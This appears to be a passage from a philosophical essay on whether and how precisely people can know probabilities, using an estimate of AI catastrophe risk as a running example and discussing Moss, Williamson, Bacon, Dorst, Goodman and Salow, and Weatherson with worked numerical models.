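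A reasonable description of the speaker's method should meet two restrictions. It shouldn't mention the answer, because that would guarantee the output. It should also leave open anything that could easily have been different and would have changed the answer without giving the speaker a better or worse reason for it, such as the order in which they read the arguments. These restrictions exclude the top row and probably the bottom one, but leave both middle rows possible. Suppose the speaker could easily have studied with another teacher, and would then have said 60 on the same evidence. If the speaker has good grounds for preferring their own training, the other teacher's students seem to be using a different method. If the two teachers were equally good and the speaker ended up with one of them by chance, 60 seems to count as an answer the same method could easily have given.

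It is also unclear which cases are close enough to matter. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne finds that philosophers who accept the safety condition rely on very different notions of closeness, none of them neutral. If a case is close whenever its chance is more than negligible, then a small chance that the speaker would have said 90 percent raises *c* to 70. If closeness means similarity to the actual case, tiny physical changes are a problem because they can lead to wildly different results.

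Hawthorne also observes that a dogmatic belief can pass a safety test if it happens to match the world. The formula for *c* has this fault. A pundit who answers "20 percent" to every question about risk could not easily have given a different answer about AI catastrophe. If the true value is 20 percent, *c* can be zero, and his belief in that exact value passes the test. He resembles Russell's stopped clock, except that the clock is soon wrong because the time changes, while the true value here stays the same.

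The remedy is to let the question vary too. If the pundit could easily have faced questions whose true answers were 3 percent and 65 percent, his method would have missed by 17 points and by 45, so *c* must be at least 45. The test then also gives a sensible result for arithmetic. A patient who carefully divides 18 by 90 gets 0.2 and would have solved similar problems correctly, so *c* can be zero and the patient can know the exact value. For a question as unusual as AI catastrophe, it is much less clear which other questions are similar enough to count.

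### Credences as knowledge

So far, knowing a probability has meant knowing that some quantity has a certain value. Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence can itself be knowledge. Someone who is 40 percent confident that it is raining may know something simply by being that confident, without any further belief about chances, their evidence, or anyone's state of mind.

This adds another reading of the speaker's "20 percent", as expressing a credence instead of reporting one. The difference matters when people disagree. People who merely report different credences don't contradict each other. But *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critical note on the book, quotes a passage where Moss finds a sense in which people disagree just by having different credences. This is the sense that matters to a third person who is making up their own mind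 and can't agree with both.

What such a person knows can't be an ordinary proposition, which is true in some possible worlds and false in others. Moss replaces it with a *probabilistic content*, which is a set of probability spaces. A probability space consists of a range of possibilities and an assignment of probabilities to them, so each space represents one fully detailed way of being confident. The content "catastrophe is exactly 0.2 likely" is the set of all spaces that assign catastrophe a probability of 0.2, whatever they assign to other things:

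{µ : µ(catastrophe) = 0.2}.

The content "catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.3 likely" is a larger set:

{µ : 0.1 ≤ µ(catastrophe) ≤ 0.3}.

Every space in the exact set also belongs to the coarse set, because 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A space that assigns catastrophe a probability of 0.25 belongs only to the coarse set. The exact content is therefore a subset of the coarse one, so anyone who believes the exact content also believes the coarse one.

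A speaker can believe that catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.3 likely without believing that it is exactly 0.2 likely, even if they have no other exact credence. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, takes seriously the possibility of having grandchildren who live past 200, but would find it very hard to say how likely this is. A person in that position has an *imprecise credence*, a state of confidence that a set of probability functions represents better than a single one does. Greco says Moss favours a view on which people believe a content if every space in their own set belongs to it. Suppose the spaces in the speaker's set assign catastrophe values from 0.15 to 0.28. Then the speaker believes the range content but not the exact one, so they might know the range but can't know the exact content, because they don't believe it.

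In Moss's book, exact credences can be knowledge, as can coarse ones. The exact examples include the 0.4 credence in rain and a 0.6 credence that somebody called Jones smokes. Moss also considers whether a person knows that Jones is *at least* 0.6 likely to smoke, and Easwaran reports a suggestion in the book's eighth chapter that imprecise credences might be better than precise ones. The examples don't settle how coarse a content must be before someone with ordinary powers of judgment can know it.

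### The sceptic and the coin

Knowledge has to be true, and it isn't obvious how a credence can be true. On Moss's view, as *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (Pavese 2020) explains it, for it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely. So if you call the speaker's 20 percent credence in catastrophe true, you are taking catastrophe to be 20 percent likely yourself. MacFarlane points out that you can therefore credit other people with probabilistic knowledge only if you believe the same content. Someone who is 60 percent confident of catastrophe can't also say that the speaker knows it to be 20 percent likely.

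Moss considers a sceptic who argues that nobody has probabilistic knowledge. A woman has checked in every possible way that a coin is fair. She tosses it but doesn't look at the result. If anyone ever has probabilistic knowledge, she knows that it is 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads. But the coin did land either heads or tails. The sceptic says that if it landed heads, then heads is certain, and if it landed tails, then there is no chance that it landed heads. The sceptic concludes that heads isn't 0.5 likely in either case, and that the woman therefore doesn't know that it is.

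Moss replies that the sceptic confuses two claims. It is certain that the coin landed either heads or tails, but it doesn't follow that heads is certain or that tails is certain, and the argument needs this stronger claim. MacFarlane accepts the reply but thinks a difficulty remains. When the woman looks at the coin, she will come to know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails. Either of these is incompatible with heads being 0.5 likely, and nobody can know two incompatible things. So if she now claims to know that heads is 0.5 likely, she has to expect that looking at the coin will give her a false belief.

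*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* gives a related argument about exact credences. Moss grants that if Jones doesn't smoke, nobody knows that she is at least 0.6 likely to smoke. By the same reasoning, if she does smoke, nobody knows that she is at most 0.6 likely to smoke. Since she either smokes or doesn't, nobody knows both claims, so nobody knows that she is exactly 0.6 likely to smoke.

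This reasoning would also apply to a range with two ends. If a catastrophe is coming, it isn't at most 0.3 likely, and if none is coming, it isn't at least 0.1 likely, so nobody could know that it is between 0.1 and 0.3 likely. A margin for error is different, because a person can allow for it by making a wider claim. Moss would answer that the meanings of words such as "if" and "likely" depend on which question a conversation is about, and that the argument switches questions partway through. The note's author doubts that this answer defeats a proof that considers the two cases separately. He or she holds that credences are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate but never true or false.

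### Can a credence be safe?

The safety condition is also hard to apply to probabilistic beliefs. It depends on whether a belief is true at nearby worlds, but a probabilistic content classifies states of information, not worlds. Moss proposes that "heads is 0.5 likely" is true at a world if that world is 0.5 likely to be one where the coin landed heads. The sceptical argument then applies again. The coin landed tails at a nearby world, and that world is certainly not one where it landed heads, so the woman's belief is false there and therefore unsafe.

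Moss answers that how likely something is can depend on how we describe it. Suppose a lottery ticket has won and a television presenter has named it "Winner". Under that name, it isn't at all unlikely to have won, but under the name "ticket 23433" it may be very unlikely. Nearby worlds can also be described in different ways. If we think of the nearby world as the one most like ours in which the coin landed tails, the woman's belief is false there. If we think of it as the one in which she tossed the coin slightly harder but which is otherwise most like ours, her belief is true there, because this description leaves open how the coin landed. Whether her belief is safe, and so whether it is knowledge, depends on how we think of the nearby worlds.

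MacFarlane objects that this concedes too much to the sceptic. In his example, a man with a lottery ticket is told that he doesn't know that he probably lost, because his ticket could easily have won, and then it wouldn't have been true that he probably lost. The man would be mystified. He bought the ticket because he could imagine winning, yet he knew all along that it probably wouldn't win. MacFarlane recommends that Moss give up safety for probabilistic contents, because safety concerns truth at worlds. Moss would then need a different condition to exclude lucky credences.

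Beddor and Goldstein retell one of Moss's own cases, which shows why such a condition is needed. Alice and her friend Bert take part in a psychology study that tells participants how likely it is that they find their friend attractive. Disgruntled lab assistants have mailed fake letters telling nearly every participant that they probably do. Alice happens to get a genuine letter with the same result, and she becomes confident that she finds Bert attractive. Her credence is correct and she has a good reason for it, but she was lucky to get a genuine letter, so her credence doesn't seem to be knowledge.

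Moss sometimes describes a different safeguard, which says that a person must rule out possibilities of error to have knowledge. Suppose 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard assault a guard. According to Moss, a jury with only this figure doesn't know that a particular prisoner is probably guilty, because it can't rule out that he is less likely to be guilty than an arbitrary prisoner in the yard. Beddor and Goldstein make this idea precise by requiring that the person would still hold the same credence after supposing any relevant possibility. They find that this requirement excludes too much knowledge. For someone with a lottery ticket, one relevant possibility is that the ticket wins, and if they supposed that, they would no longer be confident of losing. The requirement therefore implies that they don't even know that they will probably lose.

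### Something to check a credence against

Beddor and Goldstein keep the safety condition and compare a person's credence with the probability given by *worldly information*, a body of information that each possible world determines. A high credence in a claim is safe only if the worldly probability of the claim is high in every nearby world where the person has that high credence. Alice's credence isn't safe, because she could easily have had the same confidence in a world where she was less likely to be attracted to Bert. But the ticket holder does know that the ticket will probably lose, because the odds are the same in all nearby worlds, including those where it wins.

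The worldly probabilities might be objective chances. A coin tossed yesterday is a problem for this proposal, because the chance that it landed heads is now either 0 or 1. Beddor and Goldstein can deal with this by using the chance before the toss. They are more troubled by a case in which a time traveller tells you that the coin you are about to toss will land heads. You can then know that it will probably land heads, although the chance is only 0.5. They therefore prefer to use a body of information that the context of a conversation selects, though they admit that how the context selects it is a difficult question.

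Their condition extends naturally from "probably" to numbers. A credence of exactly 0.2 would be safe if the worldly probability was exactly 0.2 in every nearby world where the person had that credence. A credence between 0.1 and 0.3 would only require the worldly probability to be in that range. If the worldly probability could easily have been 0.21 while the credence stayed at 0.2, a margin for error is needed again, because the exact credence isn't safe but the coarse one may be.

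Mahtani's problem arises again. Suppose the worldly probability is 0.2 in every nearby world, and somebody has a credence of 0.2 because 2 is their lucky number. Because the probability doesn't vary across nearby worlds, there is none in which they have this credence and it is wrong, so the credence meets the safety condition.

We can fill this gap by considering how the judgment could have varied. The guesser could easily have had a credence of 0.7 while the worldly probability was still 0.2. We can also require that the person's method could not easily have produced a credence more than *c* away from the worldly probability. The guesser then fails for any *c* below 0.5, while someone who calculates the number carefully passes even with a very small *c*. This requirement excludes a kind of luck that Beddor and Goldstein's condition allows, provided we can say what counts as the same method.

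Adding the variation test to safety does not complete a definition of knowledge. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne has an argument that raises a problem for any attempt to complete safety with one more condition. Suppose a man believes one thing safely but without justification, and another with justification but not safely. He infers that at least one of the two is true. This conclusion is both safe and justified, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Similarly, a probability estimate could pass the variation test without seeming to be knowledge, if someone's upbringing had by luck left them with a steady habit of giving accurate answers for bad reasons.

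Moss can't adopt the test without adopting some standard of this kind. The formula for *c* needs a true value, and on Moss's account of truth, people can judge whether a credence is true only by relying on their own. Suppose the person whose method could easily have given anything from 40 to 45 percent has a credence of 0.42. In their view the true value is 42 percent, so none of their nearby answers is off by more than 3 points, and they can credit themselves with knowing that catastrophe is between 39 and 45 percent likely. Someone whose credence is 0.2 will find errors of up to 25 points in the same answers. On Moss's account, anyone who says which of them is right must also rely on their own credence. But if *v* is a chance or an evidential probability, at least one of them is wrong about how large the errors are, whether or not anyone can tell which.

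## Knowing how strongly one's own evidence supports a claim

Even if a body of evidence necessarily supports a claim to the degree it does, people may be unsure what their evidence is. Williamson counts everything people know as their evidence, and since people don't always know what they know, they may not know what to put into his formula for evidential probability.

Williamson keeps the calculation simple by giving every case the same prior weight. The evidential probability of a claim is then the proportion of epistemically possible cases in which it is true.

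### A probability that changes quickly

Suppose an unmarked dial has 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a woman who looks at it has a margin for error of two steps. The hand is at 28, so for all she knows it could be anywhere from 26 to 30. The claim that the hand is somewhere from 30 to 59 is true at one of these five positions, so its evidential probability for her is 1/5.

But she doesn't know that the hand is at 28. If it were at 29, she couldn't rule out any position from 27 to 31, and the claim is true at two of those positions.

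| If the hand is at | She can't exclude | Evidential probability of "30 to 59" |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 24 to 28 | 0 percent |
| 27 | 25 to 29 | 0 percent |
| 28 | 26 to 30 | 20 percent |
| 29 | 27 to 31 | 40 percent |
| 30 | 28 to 32 | 60 percent |

All five rows are compatible with what she knows. The probability is exactly 20 percent, but she doesn't know that. She doesn't even know that it is between 10 and 30 percent, because for all she knows it could be 0, 40 or 60. She does know that it is at most 60 percent. She may know the whole table and still not know which row applies to her.

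Sharper eyesight doesn't solve this. Suppose her margin is only one step and the hand is at 29. The probability is 1/3, but it would be 0 if the hand were at 28 and 2/3 if it were at 30. With a margin of *h* steps, moving the hand *h* steps changes the probability by *h*/(2*h* + 1), unless it reaches 0 or 100 percent first. The change is 33 percentage points for a margin of one step, 40 for two and 49 for 20. On a dial with very fine positions, the possible values therefore extend about 50 points either side of the true one, however good her eyesight is.

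Better eyesight makes the problem rarer. When the hand is far enough from both ends of the range from 30 to 59, she knows that the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 100 percent. This happens at 44 of the 60 positions with a margin of two steps, and at 52 with a margin of one.

### A probability that changes slowly

Suppose the dial controls a machine that may light a lamp. With the hand at 28, the chance that the lamp lights is 20 percent, and each step clockwise raises the chance by half a percentage point. The woman knows how the chance depends on the hand's position, and her margin is again two steps. The chance at the positions she can't exclude is 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5 or 21 percent, so she knows that it is between 19 and 21 percent, but not that it is exactly 20. If she knows nothing else relevant, the evidential probability that the lamp lights is the average chance over those positions.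 For all she knows, this average could also be any of the same five values.

The width of the range depends on how fast the probability changes across the cases she can't exclude. In the first example it changes by up to 20 points per step, so two steps can change it by 40 points. In the lamp example two steps change it by only one point. Sharper eyesight helps with the lamp, because reducing the margin to one step narrows the range to between 19.5 and 20.5 percent. In the first example, sharper eyesight also reduces the number of steps, but each step then changes the probability more.

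The evidence about AI could contain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the speaker who says "20 percent" has read that a certain method keeps advanced AI systems under control. The evidential probability of catastrophe is 5 percent if they know that the method works, and 20 percent if they know only that somebody says it works. A speaker who knows that the method works, but can't tell whether they know it, has an evidential probability of 5 percent but can't rule out that it is 20 percent. Many smaller facts might each change the probability by only a fraction of a percentage point, so being unsure about any one of them would have little effect.

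### Whether a fair coin is an exception

If the probability is the same in every case a person can't exclude, they should be able to know it exactly. A fair coin looks like an example, because someone who knows that a coin is fair knows that its chance of landing tails is exactly 50 percent. But Bacon argues in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance* that if evidence is everything a person knows, the evidential probability of tails is not 50 percent.

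Suppose a woman knows that 1,000 fair coins will be flipped tomorrow. Bacon assumes she can know that some sequences of results, such as 1,000 heads, won't happen. Otherwise, Bacon argues, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns about chances from experience. If she were unsure whether the coins were fair or all double-headed, seeing 1,000 heads should let her know that they were double-headed. It couldn't do so if she were unable to rule out that fair coins would all land heads.

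This assumption implies that, on her evidence, the probability of 1,000 heads is zero, although each coin has a nonzero probability of landing heads. The results are therefore not independent on her evidence, which is odd because no coin can affect any other.

Bacon then adds three assumptions about what happens when she sees how one coin landed. First, she adds that result to her knowledge and keeps everything she already knew. Second, seeing the result doesn't rule out any combination of results for the other coins that was possible before. Third, the number of sequences that remain possible doesn't depend on which coin she looked at. None of Bacon's assumptions mentions a margin for error, but together they imply one: the possible sequences are exactly those that differ from the actual one in at most *k* places, for some number *k*.

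To see how this affects the probabilities, suppose there are three coins, all three will land tails, and *k* is 1. The possible sequences are the one with all tails and the three with a single head. The first coin lands tails in three of these four, so the evidential probability that it lands tails is 75 percent. With 1,000 coins and a *k* of 10, the probability of tails for any coin that will in fact land tails is 99 percent. With a *k* of 60 it is still 94 percent, although someone with a margin that large couldn't rule out that the first 60 coins would all land heads.

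For a coin that will land heads, the evidential probability of tails is only about 1 percent when *k* is 10. Since she doesn't know how a given coin will land, for all she knows the evidential probability of tails is 99 percent or 1 percent. She knows that the *chance* of tails is 50 percent, but that isn't the evidential probability. Yet she meets the condition that Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne find compelling in *Knowing Against the Odds*: if you know that a coin is fair and it may be flipped, then for all you know it will land tails.

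Bacon concludes that people can't use a probability of this kind to decide how to bet or to measure how justified they are, since it would be irrational to bet heavily on a coin one knows to be fair. Bacon suggests counting something as evidence only if its chance is already 1. This would include what a person has seen or remembers, but not their knowledge that tomorrow's coins won't all land heads. The evidential probability of tails would then be 50 percent again.

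Another response is to reject one of the assumptions. Perhaps the woman can exclude only surprising sequences, such as all heads. Bacon replies that the puzzle also arises for blank metal discs, for which no sequence is more surprising than any other. But Bacon's model implies that if all the coins were going to land heads and *k* were 10, she would be in a position to know beforehand that at least 990 of them would. Bacon answers that nobody would believe this, so nobody would actually know it. It is still hard to accept that she could know it, and this gives some reason to doubt the assumptions.

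### Knowing something that one probably doesn't know

The first woman knows at most that the hand is somewhere from 26 to 30. By the 1 in 2*h* + 1 rule for the unmarked clock, on her own evidence the probability that she knows this is only 20 percent. Williamson calls this *improbable knowing*. With a margin of 50 very small steps, the probability would be less than 1 percent.

The effect remains even if she is unsure of her margin. Suppose that, on her evidence, her margin is equally likely to be larger or smaller than its actual size. She wouldn't know the claim if the margin were larger, and the probability that she knew it would be below one half if the margin had its actual size. Williamson shows that even if she would certainly know the claim with any smaller margin, the overall probability that she knows it can't exceed one half.

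A speaker who wants to be confident that they know their claim, and aren't just right about it, needs to state a wider range. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 17 percent and the speaker can judge it with a margin of 5 points. Counting only whole percentages, they can't exclude any of the 11 values from 12 to 22. They would know "12 to 22 percent" only if the value were 17, so the probability that they know it is 1 in 11. They would know "10 to 30 percent" at eight of the 11 values, a probability of 73 percent, and "5 to 35 percent" at all 11.

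Improbable knowing also causes trouble for the view that people may believe whatever is probable enough on their evidence. If the margin for error spans enough steps, it is almost certain on the woman's evidence that the hand is in a particular range *and* that she doesn't know it is. But it seems absurd to believe "it's raining and I don't know that it's raining." Williamson also draws a practical conclusion. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to do something only if he knows a certain fact, and he does know it, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't know it. Williamson thinks it is still rational for him to act. If he doesn't act, his misleading evidence excuses his inaction but doesn't justify it.

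### When the expected probability differs from the actual one

The five possible values in the first example are 0, 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent, which average 24 percent. The claim is 20 percent probable on the woman's evidence, but the expected value of that probability on the same evidence is 24 percent.

This violates the *reflection principle*, which says that the probability of a claim, given that its evidential probability is *c*, must be *c*. If the principle held, the average would have to be 20. In fact, if she learned that the evidential probability was 20 percent, she could work out that the hand was at 28 and the claim was certainly false. If she learned that it was 60 percent, she could work out that the hand was at 30 and the claim was certainly true.

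Williamson proves that in models like this one the principle holds only if the possible cases fall into separate groups and the person knows the same things in every case within a group. Suppose the woman couldn't see the hand but could read a display that said "26 to 30" whenever the hand was at one of those positions. She would have the same evidence at all five, the probability would be 20 percent at each, and she could know that it was exactly 20. A patient who works out the meaning of a test result from printed figures is in a similar position.

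*Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) uses the clock to raise a puzzle about how confident to be. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which seems to be at 21 minutes. Her credence that it is at exactly 21 is 0.3, and she spreads the rest over nearby positions. Someone she trusts then gives her a chart showing that the rational credence for her to have in "21" is 0.3 if the hand is at 21 and lower if it is anywhere else. Since Chloe thinks the hand is probably not at 21, she should think that 0.3 is probably too high and certainly not too low.

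Normally that would be a reason to lower it. Christensen compares Chloe with Brayden, a Republican who is 70 percent confident that a Democrat will be the next US president. Brayden learns that he almost always overestimates how likely unpleasant outcomes are, so he clearly ought to become less confident. But if Chloe lowers her credence, she departs from a chart that seems correct. She could ignore her thoughts about which credence is rational, but in other cases that would be reckless. A pilot who has just calculated that there is enough fuel, and then notices that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair judgment, shouldn't simply trust the calculation.

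The philosopher Adam Elga uses the clock to argue for a different reflection principle. Dorst (2016) explains in *Evidence* that, for Elga, learning which credences are rational can provide new evidence. Chloe should therefore ask what credence would be rational for someone who had also learned this. If she learned that 0.3 was the rational credence in "21", she could infer from the chart that the hand was at 21, and should become certain of it. Under this principle she can keep her credence of 0.3 until she learns more.

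### How uncertain evidence can still be a guide

In the same draft, Dorst objects that Elga's principle permits evidence that is bound to mislead. Suppose an observer can read a 12-position clock only to within one step. If the hand is at 2, she can't exclude 1, 2 or 3. Two of these are odd, so her evidence favours "odd", although 2 is even. Her evidence favours the wrong answer at every other position too, and she can know this before she looks, so she would do better to bet against her evidence. The example works only if the margin is an odd number of steps. With a margin of two, her evidence favours the right answer, because three of the five possible positions match the true one in being odd or even. The puzzle may therefore come from counting in whole steps.

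The later version, Dorst's *Evidence*, replaces reflection with a principle called Trust. In its simplest form, the principle is that if you learn that your evidence supports a claim to *at least* some degree, you should be at least that confident of it. The claim that the hand is between 30 and 59 satisfies this condition. If the woman learned that the claim's evidential probability was at least 40 percent, only positions 29 and 30 would remain possible, and her credence should rise from 20 to 50 percent. She can be guided by facts about her evidence without knowing exactly how strong it is.

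Dorst also argues that people should often be unsure how strong their evidence is. Suppose the speaker is certain that the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.2, and then meets an equally competent colleague who has the same evidence and is more confident. The speaker would have to conclude that the colleague had misjudged the evidence, and could ignore the disagreement. If it would be wrong to ignore it, the speaker shouldn't have been certain about the 0.2. There can be reason for such doubt even without a disagreement. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that nearly all evidence is partly evidence about what one's evidence supports.

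Trust limits these doubts only loosely. If the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.2, the speaker can be at most 25 percent confident that it supports catastrophe to degree 0.8 or more, and at most 50 percent confident that the degree is 0.4 or more. But they could be as much as two-thirds confident that the degree is at least 0.3. So a speaker who obeys Trust may still not know that the probability is "roughly 20 percent".

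Trust is also incompatible with Williamson's description of the clock. Trust implies that people who should be sure of something should also be sure that they should be sure of it, which is close to the KK principle. With the hand at 28, the woman is sure that it is between 26 and 30. If she learned that her evidence supported that claim only to degree 0.8 or less, she could infer that the hand wasn't at 28, but she would still be sure that it was between 26 and 30. Dorst therefore has to reject the clock model, though not the idea that people may be unsure how strongly their evidence supports a claim.

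### Whether the clock confuses two kinds of error

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that Christensen and Elga misunderstand what ideally rational credences are. Suppose a doctor is 80 percent confident that a patient has hepatitis, because 80 percent of patients with the same symptoms have it. Her credence matches the frequency, but her evidence leaves the answer open, so she will be wrong about some patients. McCutcheon calls this random error, and thinks that even ideally rational people are subject to it. A credence of 50 percent would be a systematic error, because it would be too low for patients like this one, and an ideally rational person doesn't make systematic errors.

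McCutcheon argues that Chloe makes a systematic error. In Christensen's story, she has her present evidence only when the hand is at 21, so "21" is true whenever she has exactly that evidence, and the ideally rational credence in it is 1. Because her credence of 0.3 isn't ideal, the story doesn't show that the reflection principle fails for ideally rational people.

On a more usual view of observation, looking at the clock is like reading the fuel gauge, and the positions an observer can't exclude surround the measurement instead of the true position. This changes the first example a lot. Suppose the woman knows her measurement is 28, and errors of up to two steps are equally likely. Her evidence is then the same wherever the hand is from 26 to 30, so she can know that the probability of "30 to 59" is exactly 20 percent. Williamson's model with real and apparent positions gives results in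 between.

| How the woman's evidence depends on the hand | Probability of "30 to 59" with the hand at 26, 27, 28, 29 or 30 | What she can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Her margin surrounds the true position | 0, 0, 20, 40 or 60 percent | at most 60 percent |
| Her margin surrounds the apparent position, 28, and widens with the error | 33, 29, 20, 29 or 33 percent | about 20 to 33 percent |
| She knows her measurement, 28, and how errors are distributed | 20 percent at every position | exactly 20 percent |

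The objection seems right for instruments whose readings and errors people have recorded. It is harder to apply to a person who can't tell an impression of "28" from an impression of "29", because they don't know their own measurement either. McCutcheon would answer that an ideally rational credence is how often a claim is true across all situations with exactly the same evidence, and that this figure exists even when ordinary people can't calculate it. The doctor can look up her figure in medical records, but nobody has records of how often evidence like ours about AI has been followed by a catastrophe. Even if there is an exact figure, the speaker can only estimate it, and could easily have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

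## How repeated trials make a chance roughly knowable

The doctor can look up an exact figure because many earlier patients had the same symptoms. Repeated trials similarly narrow the range in which a chance could lie, though they rarely reveal its exact value. *Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) gives a model for calculating how much they narrow it.

### A question, a ranking and a threshold

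The model starts with a question, its possible answers, the probability of each answer on a person's evidence, and a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. We rank the answers from most to least probable and go down the list, taking tied answers together, until the answers taken have a total probability of at least *t*. It is rational to believe that the true answer is one of these, but not to believe anything stronger.

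The woman who picked a die blindly from the crate of 36 knows the inventory and wants to know her die's chance of red. She starts with the most likely answer, 20 percent, which covers six dice. Adding 19 and 21 percent brings the total to 16 dice, 18 and 22 bring it to 24, 17 and 23 to 30, and 16 and 24 to 34. If *t* is 0.9, she stops there, since 34/36 is about 0.94, and believes that the chance is between 16 and 24 percent. If *t* is 0.95, she has to include all 36 dice.

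If her die has a 20 percent chance, so that the most probable answer is true, then on this model she also *knows* that the chance is between 16 and 24 percent. The safety condition is stricter, because she could just as easily have picked one of the two dice outside that range. Goodman and Salow judge cases by how *normal* they are, not by how close they are to the actual one, and they count a case as more normal the more probable its answer to the question is.

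Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, give a reason for using normality rather than closeness to decide what someone can rule out. If one case is close to another, the other is also close to it. Suppose Bjorn weighs 150 pounds but his scale reads 175. He can't tell his true weight from the display, so for all he knows he weighs 175. If closeness decided what he could rule out, then a Bjorn who did weigh 175 couldn't rule out 150 either, and he would learn very little from an accurate reading. Normality avoids this because a large error is less normal than a small one. Bjorn can therefore rule out a large error when the reading is accurate, even though he can't rule out a small one when the reading is far off.

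What someone can believe depends heavily on the question they ask. If the woman asks *which* die she has, all 36 answers are equally probable, so she can't believe anything that doesn't follow from the inventory. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, make the same point with 100 tosses of a fair coin. Someone who asks how many heads there will be can believe that there won't be more than 90, but someone who asks for the exact sequence can't, because every sequence is equally probable.

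### Reading a chance from a run of trials

In the 2021 paper, a noisy scale measures how much heavier an apple is than an orange. Suppose it reads 30 grams and, on the user's evidence, the true difference follows a bell curve centred on 30 grams with a standard deviation of 5 grams. Every exact difference has a probability of zero, so the model ranks differences by the height of the curve instead. About 95.4 percent of the area under the curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so with *t* at about 0.954, the user believes the true difference is between 20 and 40 grams.

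A run of trials can serve as a scale for a chance. Goodman and Salow note that someone who rolls a die often enough can learn how many of its faces are red. Suppose the woman now has a weighted die with no inventory, and its chance of red could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. She rolls it *n* times, and the share of reds, *p*, is her reading. By the usual normal approximation, her evidence about the chance follows a bell curve centred on *p*, with a standard deviation of

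√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 20 of 100 rolls are red, the estimated chance of red is 20 percent, and the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Two standard deviations on each side give a range from 12 to 28 percent.

| Rolls | Reds | Standard deviation | What she can believe about the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 points | 12 to 28 percent |
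| 400 | 80 | 2 points | 16 to 24 percent |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 points | 19.2 to 20.8 percent |

The approximation is good enough here. An exact calculation for 100 rolls, starting with every chance equally probable, raises both ends of the range by slightly less than one point. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant and that no roll affects another.

Halving the range takes four times as many rolls. "Roughly 20 percent", meaning 10 to 30 percent, takes relatively few, since 13 reds in 65 rolls are enough to believe it. All these figures depend on the threshold. If *t* is 0.997, the range extends three standard deviations on either side of the reading, and 100 rolls support only "8 to 32 percent". Goodman and Salow don't defend any particular threshold, and their examples use values as far apart as 0.75 and 0.99999999.

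The model also shows how people could learn about chances without Bacon's assumption that they can know in advance that fair coins won't all land heads. Goodman and Salow describe a bag with one fair coin and one double-headed coin. You draw a coin, flip it 100 times and get heads every time. The probability that it is the fair coin is now 1/(2¹⁰⁰ + 1), so you can know that it is double-headed. But before the flips, if the question was exactly what would happen, you couldn't rule out that the coin was fair and would land heads 100 times, since a fair coin was as likely to produce that sequence as any other. The drawback of doing without Bacon's assumption is that seeing 100 heads lets you rule out a coincidence that you couldn't rule out beforehand, which many philosophers have thought impossible.

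### When the reading is off

What the woman can rationally believe depends only on her evidence, but what she knows also depends on the true chance. Suppose 20 of her 100 rolls are red but the true chance of red is 24 percent, one standard deviation away. Goodman and Salow offer two definitions of knowledge for such cases, one in the spirit of Williamson and one in the spirit of Stalnaker, and remain neutral between them.

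Both definitions use the probability, on her evidence, of an error of at least a given size. For the true value, which is one standard deviation from the reading, this is about 0.317. On the Williamson-style definition, she can rule out a value only if its probability is no more than 1 − *t* times the probability for the true value. That limit is 0.0455 × 0.317, or about 0.0144, which corresponds to an error of about 2.45 standard deviations, so she knows only that the chance is between 10.2 and 29.8 percent. On the Stalnaker-style definition, she can rule out any value that is outside the range of belief and farther from the reading than the true value is. Since the true value, 24 percent, is inside the range of belief, she can rule out everything outside it, and she knows that the chance is between 12 and 28 percent.

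Williamson's own rule for the clock gives a third answer because it extends the range by the margin plus the whole error. The figures below are distances from the reading, measured in standard deviations, with a margin of two.

| Distance of the true value from the reading | Known range, Williamson-style definition | Known range, Stalnaker-style definition | Known range, margin plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
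| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 3 | 5 |

The woman can't work out her own known range, because she would need to know the true chance. But we can say when she knows a particular claim. On the Williamson-style definition, if she sees 20 reds in 100 rolls, she knows that the chance is between 10 and 30 percent provided that it is really between about 15.6 and 24.4 percent.

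Weatherson, in *Margins and Errors*, defends the rule of margin plus error for measuring devices. If an object weighs 830 grams and a digital scale with a 10-gram margin reads 832, the user is justified in believing, correctly, that the weight is between 822 and 842 grams. But if the scale had read exactly 830, the user would have known only that the weight was between 820 and 840 grams, and couldn't have ruled out 821. Weatherson thinks that nobody can learn from a less accurate reading what they couldn't have learned from a perfect one. The user therefore doesn't know that the weight isn't 821 grams, so the justified true belief isn't knowledge.

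Weatherson doesn't apply this argument to random samples, which matters for dice. In his example, a survey of 500 people finds that 28 percent have some feature, when the figure for the whole population is 26 percent. With a margin of 4 points, he thinks the researcher can know that the population figure is between 24 and 32 percent, without widening that range to allow for the 2-point error. Unlike an inaccurate scale, the survey needs no adjustment, because it gave the correct figure for the people it asked, and random samples often differ a little from the population.

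A run of dice rolls is like the survey, so this favours leaving the range at two standard deviations. But a true value at the edge of the range would be inside it only by luck, since a few more reds would have moved the range past it. The Williamson-style definition looks like a sensible compromise, and in the survey it gives a known range of about 23 to 33 percent.

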